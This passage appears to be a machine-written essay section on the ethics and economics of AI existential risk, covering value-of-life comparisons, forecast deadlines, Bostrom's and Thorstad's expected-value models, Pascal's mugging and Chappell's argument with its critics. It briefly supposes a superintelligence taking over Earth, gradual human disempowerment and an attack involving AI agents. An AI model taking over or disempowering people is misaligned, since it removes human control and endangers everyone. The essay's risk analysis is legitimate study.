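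People can worry about existential risk and present harms at the same time more easily than a parliament can legislate on both. The experiments therefore don't rule out that work on existential risk takes money or legislators' time that would otherwise go to present harms. Some measures address both. Better controls on AI agents could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and might also make a takeover harder.

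Where the two compete, the value of a statistical life allows a rough comparison. Suppose one programme would certainly prevent 1,000 American deaths a year for ten years, and another at the same cost would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The first would save 10,000 lives, and the second would save 340,000 American lives on average. The second is therefore better unless its supporters have overestimated its effect more than 34-fold, which they might have, since the risk is so hard to measure. A government could reasonably fund both, particularly if the first few million dollars in each area would do the most good.

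*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) suggests that the dispute is not a clash of values between people who care about the future and people who care about those suffering now. The study used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. It compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the two conclusions were incompatible. For arguments about AI's effects on jobs, the figure was 37%.

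The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and claims about causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Values mattered more in disputes about AI companions, where people disagreed about whether relief from loneliness counts as real connection.

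Podcast guests are not a random sample, and the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements because the speakers never stated them. The finding still fits what Rosenberg and colleagues learned from eight weeks of debate between concerned experts and sceptics. If the finding is right, agreeing on the value of a life would not settle how much to spend, because people would still disagree about the size of the risk and what would reduce it.

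### What a nearer date changes

People have often set AI risk aside because it seemed too far away to act on. If someone discounts future benefits by 3% a year, preventing a death 50 years from now counts 23% as much as preventing one today, while preventing one three years from now counts 92% as much. Many people alive today would also die of other causes before a danger 50 years away arrived. A reader who thinks there is a 43% chance that advanced AI will arrive within three years can't use either reason to ignore the risk. They can still argue that the risk is small or that nothing useful can be done about it.

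In principle, preparation should start when the time left equals the time preparation will take, but neither is known, so a person who waits for that point is likely to start too late. Suppose the reader's 43% chance of arrival within three years includes a 28% chance within two years and a 12% chance within one. Preparations that take two years then have a 28% chance of finishing too late if they start now, and a 43% chance if they start a year from now.

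Many people plan for the median date, by which they think advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), an online forum post, argues that the deadline should be the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival, because the stakes are so high. It puts that date in 2026 and calls for a global treaty before then. Commenters pointed out that, to meet the criteria of one of the forecasts behind the 10%, a system has to do little more than pass a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a reading test, and finish an old video game. A system could do all of that without being dangerous. One commenter put the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2035 at less than one in 10,000.

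The principle can be right even if that date is wrong. If being unprepared for a year when AI arrives would be ten times as bad as preparing for that year unnecessarily, it is worth preparing for any year with more than a 10% chance of arrival. If it would be 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The illustrative reader gives each of the next three years a chance of more than 10%, so at a ratio of ten they should prepare for all three, even though their median date is later than that.

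Planning for an early date also changes which preparations make sense. A treaty that takes years to negotiate can't protect anyone from AI that arrives in ten months, but emergency powers to halt a dangerous system might. People who plan only for the median date might set up those powers too late, but planning only for the earliest date might lead them to neglect research and treaties that would be valuable if AI took longer.

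The reader's table shows how the warning changes the value of fast and slow remedies. A remedy that takes three years to work, as a new university programme for safety researchers might, can reduce only the risk from AI that arrives after that. This risk fell from 4.8 to 3.4 percentage points after the warning, so the slow remedy became about 29% less valuable. A remedy that works immediately can reduce the whole risk, which rose from 7.8 to 9.9 points, so the fast remedy became about 27% more valuable. These percentages assume that each remedy still removes the same fraction of the risk it can affect.

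## How much future generations should add to the weight

The case for lowering the risk has so far been based only on the harm to people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and some philosophers think this would be by far the greater loss. If they are right, even a tiny reduction in the risk could matter more than almost anything else people do.

### Why the future might outweigh the present

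In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas the second war would end civilisation after a few thousand.

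Bostrom turns this into a calculation. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives on average:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The number of future people would be far larger if humanity settled space. Bostrom concludes that people acting out of impartial concern for humanity should generally do whatever most reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe. Ord, who estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six, also gives great weight to humanity's potential.

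Bostrom's calculation assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one and that future lives will mostly be good. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* gives reasons to hope that our descendants could have vastly better lives, though it acknowledges that modern civilisation does terrible things, such as factory farming. Someone who saw a 60% chance of a future as good as Bostrom hopes and a 40% chance of an equally bad one would value survival at only a fifth of his figure. The calculation also assumes that if humanity avoids a catastrophe now, it will have a long future and not suffer another catastrophe soon after.

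### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad attacks the assumption about a long future in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

V = v × (1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance that it prevents extinction is f × r. It would save this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/r. The gain is therefore

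f × r × v/r = f × v

An action that removes 10% of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20% the action is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A one-point cut gains half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

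Bostrom's method would value cutting existential risk from 20% to 18% at 200,000 centuries of human survival, which is 2% of the ten million centuries in a billion years. But if the risk is 20% every century, humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty.

Thorstad also considers cases in which later centuries are more valuable. If value kept rising steadily, so that the hundredth century from now was worth 100 times as much as this one, the same action would gain half a century. If value rose with the square of time, so that the hundredth century was worth 10,000 times as much, it would gain 4.5 centuries. Without growth in value, even removing 10% of the risk from every century gains only about 0.56 of a century.

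A tenth of a century is still worth about a billion lives at today's population, so Thorstad's result leaves plenty of reason to make a cut that large. The result matters more for very small cuts. An action that removed a trillionth of the risk would gain a hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

### A short period of danger

Most people who think the risk is high don't expect it to stay high. They believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to manage it. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival is worth about 1,000 centuries, so the gain is

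2% × 1,000 = 20 centuries

This is 200 times the gain without a fall in risk. For the illustrative reader, who puts the risk from AI this century at 9.9%, the gain would be about 10 centuries. But the gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer or the risk falls less. The table applies Thorstad's formula to the same action, with the risk at 20% while the danger lasts.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
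|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 centuries gained | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the hypothesis as fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk of less than 1% per century. Those limits are too generous if the elevated risk is 20% per century, since even 20 centuries at that level remove most of the benefit.

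If only this century is dangerous, removing a given fraction of the risk is more valuable when the risk is higher, which reverses Thorstad's conclusion about pessimism. If the danger lasts five centuries, this is true only up to a risk of about 20% per century. Above that, humanity would probably die out in one of the other four centuries even if it survived this one.

### Whether surviving the AI transition would make later centuries safer

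Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a large fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how this would happen. Greater international unity, for example, would make governments care about everyone's safety rather than only their own citizens', but this would make the problem less than seven times as important to China and India, which each already contain more than 15% of the world's people.

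Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model offers a more precise reason. In the model, people have more to lose as they grow richer, so they should spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it. The model's result also depends on societies spending the right amount, and each country would prefer to let others pay.

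Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away. The philosopher Richard Chappell replies in *X-Risk Agnosticism* that nobody can be that sure what technology will exist even a few centuries from now.

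Thorstad's paper leaves out AI, which is the most important case here. Chappell suggests that well-behaved AI could improve people's defences more than their weapons, perhaps by detecting threats much better than today's police can. The danger might also come mainly from the transition. If people have to hand over most work to AI only once, they won't face that risk again after doing it safely.

Surviving the AI transition might not bring a lasting fall in risk. People survived the invention of nuclear weapons, but the weapons have remained dangerous ever since. Someone could likewise build a dangerous AI system long after the first safe ones, or use safe ones to invent something worse. Risk would fall only if the transition also left behind a lasting way to prevent this, and an institution strong enough to do so could cause harm of its own.

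*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates that harm with a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological terrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable by permanently restricting freedom and diversity. If an unrestricted future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Under Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe, people would accept the government, even though that is the worse option. The paper therefore advises people to care about both survival and which values and institutions become permanent after advanced AI arrives.

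A fall in risk can matter even if it is unlikely. A reader who gave the 20-century gain a 10% chance, and otherwise expected the risk to stay constant, would put the average gain at 2.1 centuries. The chance of a very long future has an even larger effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. If humanity had a 1% chance of lasting that long once it got through this century, cutting this century's risk by two percentage points would be worth at least 2,000 centuries, almost all of it from that unlikely outcome.

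### Pascal's mugging and very small probabilities

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic to save an enormous number of lives in return. The man thinks there is almost no chance that the stranger will do this. But if he decides only by multiplying benefits by their probabilities, the stranger can always name a number of lives large enough to make handing over the wallet the better choice. Almost everyone thinks it would be absurd to hand it over.

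Chappell is inclined to treat the size of such a promise as a reason to think it proportionately less likely. Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. That would justify refusing the stranger, but it can go wrong when small risks add up. Someone who ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore 10,000 independent risks of one in two million each, which together amount to 0.5%. A third possibility is that value has an upper limit, in which case the stranger can't keep raising his offer. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a hundred billion people living freely and very happily on a restored Earth, and doubts that any better future would justify a 99.9% risk of extinction to get it.

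How much this problem matters for AI depends on the size of the risk. The table compares Thorstad's earlier figure of one in five million with a risk of 5%, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone.

| | Risk of one in five million | Risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss among 8 billion people alive now | 1,600 lives | 400 million lives |
| Average loss of future lives, using Bostrom's 10¹⁶ | 2 billion lives | 500 trillion lives |

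If the risk of existential catastrophe is one in five million, the lives of people now alive justify about as much effort as an ordinary public health programme. Anyone who demands great sacrifices at that level of risk has to multiply a minute probability by a vast number of future people, as the stranger in Pascal's mugging does. If the risk is 5%, the expected loss of 400 million living people justifies a very large effort, even to someone who gives future people no weight. Chappell's cut-off for ignoring the risk, around one in a million, lies between the two.

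A single person's contribution might reduce the risk by only one in a billion. On average, that would save eight people now alive, so a person could have good reason to contribute even without considering the distant future.

### Possible people and unknown effects

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, people who are never born miss nothing, so the loss of 10¹⁶ possible lives does not make extinction any worse. The deaths of everyone alive would still be terrible, and their projects would be left unfinished. Person-affecting views therefore don't weaken the cost-benefit case for protecting the living.

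These views have trouble explaining what is wrong with some catastrophes that people survive. A permanent dictatorship, for example, would change who met whom and therefore which children were born. Almost no one born centuries later would be worse off because of it, since without it they would not have existed. Yet it seems clearly bad. Some people hold instead that we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but none to create happy ones. On that view, future lives can only count against humanity's survival, since some of them will be miserable.

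Another doubt is whether anyone can know the long-run effects of their actions. Safety techniques and pauses can both backfire, as described earlier. If a measure had a 55% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point and a 45% chance of raising it by one point, the expected cut would be only a tenth of a point. Someone who could not say which outcome was more likely would have no reason to support the measure.

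Chappell distinguishes this difficulty from complete ignorance. He argues that we can reasonably expect the inventor of the paperclip to have increased the number of paperclip-shaped objects that will ever exist, even though countless other consequences are unknown. The same reasoning makes it reasonable to believe that preventing extinction leads to more future people. It is less helpful for judging whether a particular law or research project will prevent extinction, which is usually what people have to decide.

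### Chappell's argument and its critics

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, January 2026) avoids most of these disputes because it needs no assumption about the value of distant generations and no precise estimate of the risk. Chappell starts from the claim that people will eventually build superintelligence, with at least a 1% chance of doing so within five years. He argues that we can't be confident humanity would long survive this, and that gradual disempowerment is a danger even without a jump in capability. Because people shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of this kind, he concludes that it warrants urgent research and precautions.

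One commenter, an AI researcher who writes as fergusq, rejected the 1%. He argued that language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, such as recognising which skills they lack and learning them efficiently. He also pointed out that Luigi Menabrea and Ada Lovelace were excited by the design for Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in the 1840s, but the first general-purpose electronic computer did not arrive until 1945. Chappell answered that Lovelace and Menabrea could have thought rapid progress more likely than in most decades and still have been 99% sure that they would meet an obstacle.

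Another commenter, David Mathers, roughly estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence in the next decade. He spread a 25% chance within 100 years evenly, which gives 2.5% per decade, then divided by five to be cautious, leaving 0.5%. He thought even that was worth worrying about. Yarrow Bouchard objected that such forecasts can't be tested. If the decade passed without artificial general intelligence, people who had said 0.002%, 2% or 60% could all still think they had been right. This is a fair objection to treating 2% as a scientific finding, but it doesn't support the 0.002% figure, which can't be tested either.

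The researcher also argued that AI risk is no longer neglected and that nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist. The attack on Hugging Face later in 2026 weakened the second point, because it gave researchers real failures to study.

Chappell's argument does not establish how dangerous superintelligence would be. A 1% chance that it arrives within five years, combined with a 15% chance that it then kills everyone, gives a 0.15% risk, or an expected loss of 12 million lives among people alive now. If the chance that it kills everyone is only 0.1%, the expected loss is 80,000 lives. Another critic, Vasco Grilo, puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, an expected loss of 800 lives. He supports some investigation and precautions but does not think more are urgently needed.

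Even someone who accepts Chappell's conclusion may have better uses for their own money. Mathers thinks society should probably spend something on reducing the risk, but he donates to animal welfare, partly because he isn't sure AI safety is the best use of an extra dollar.
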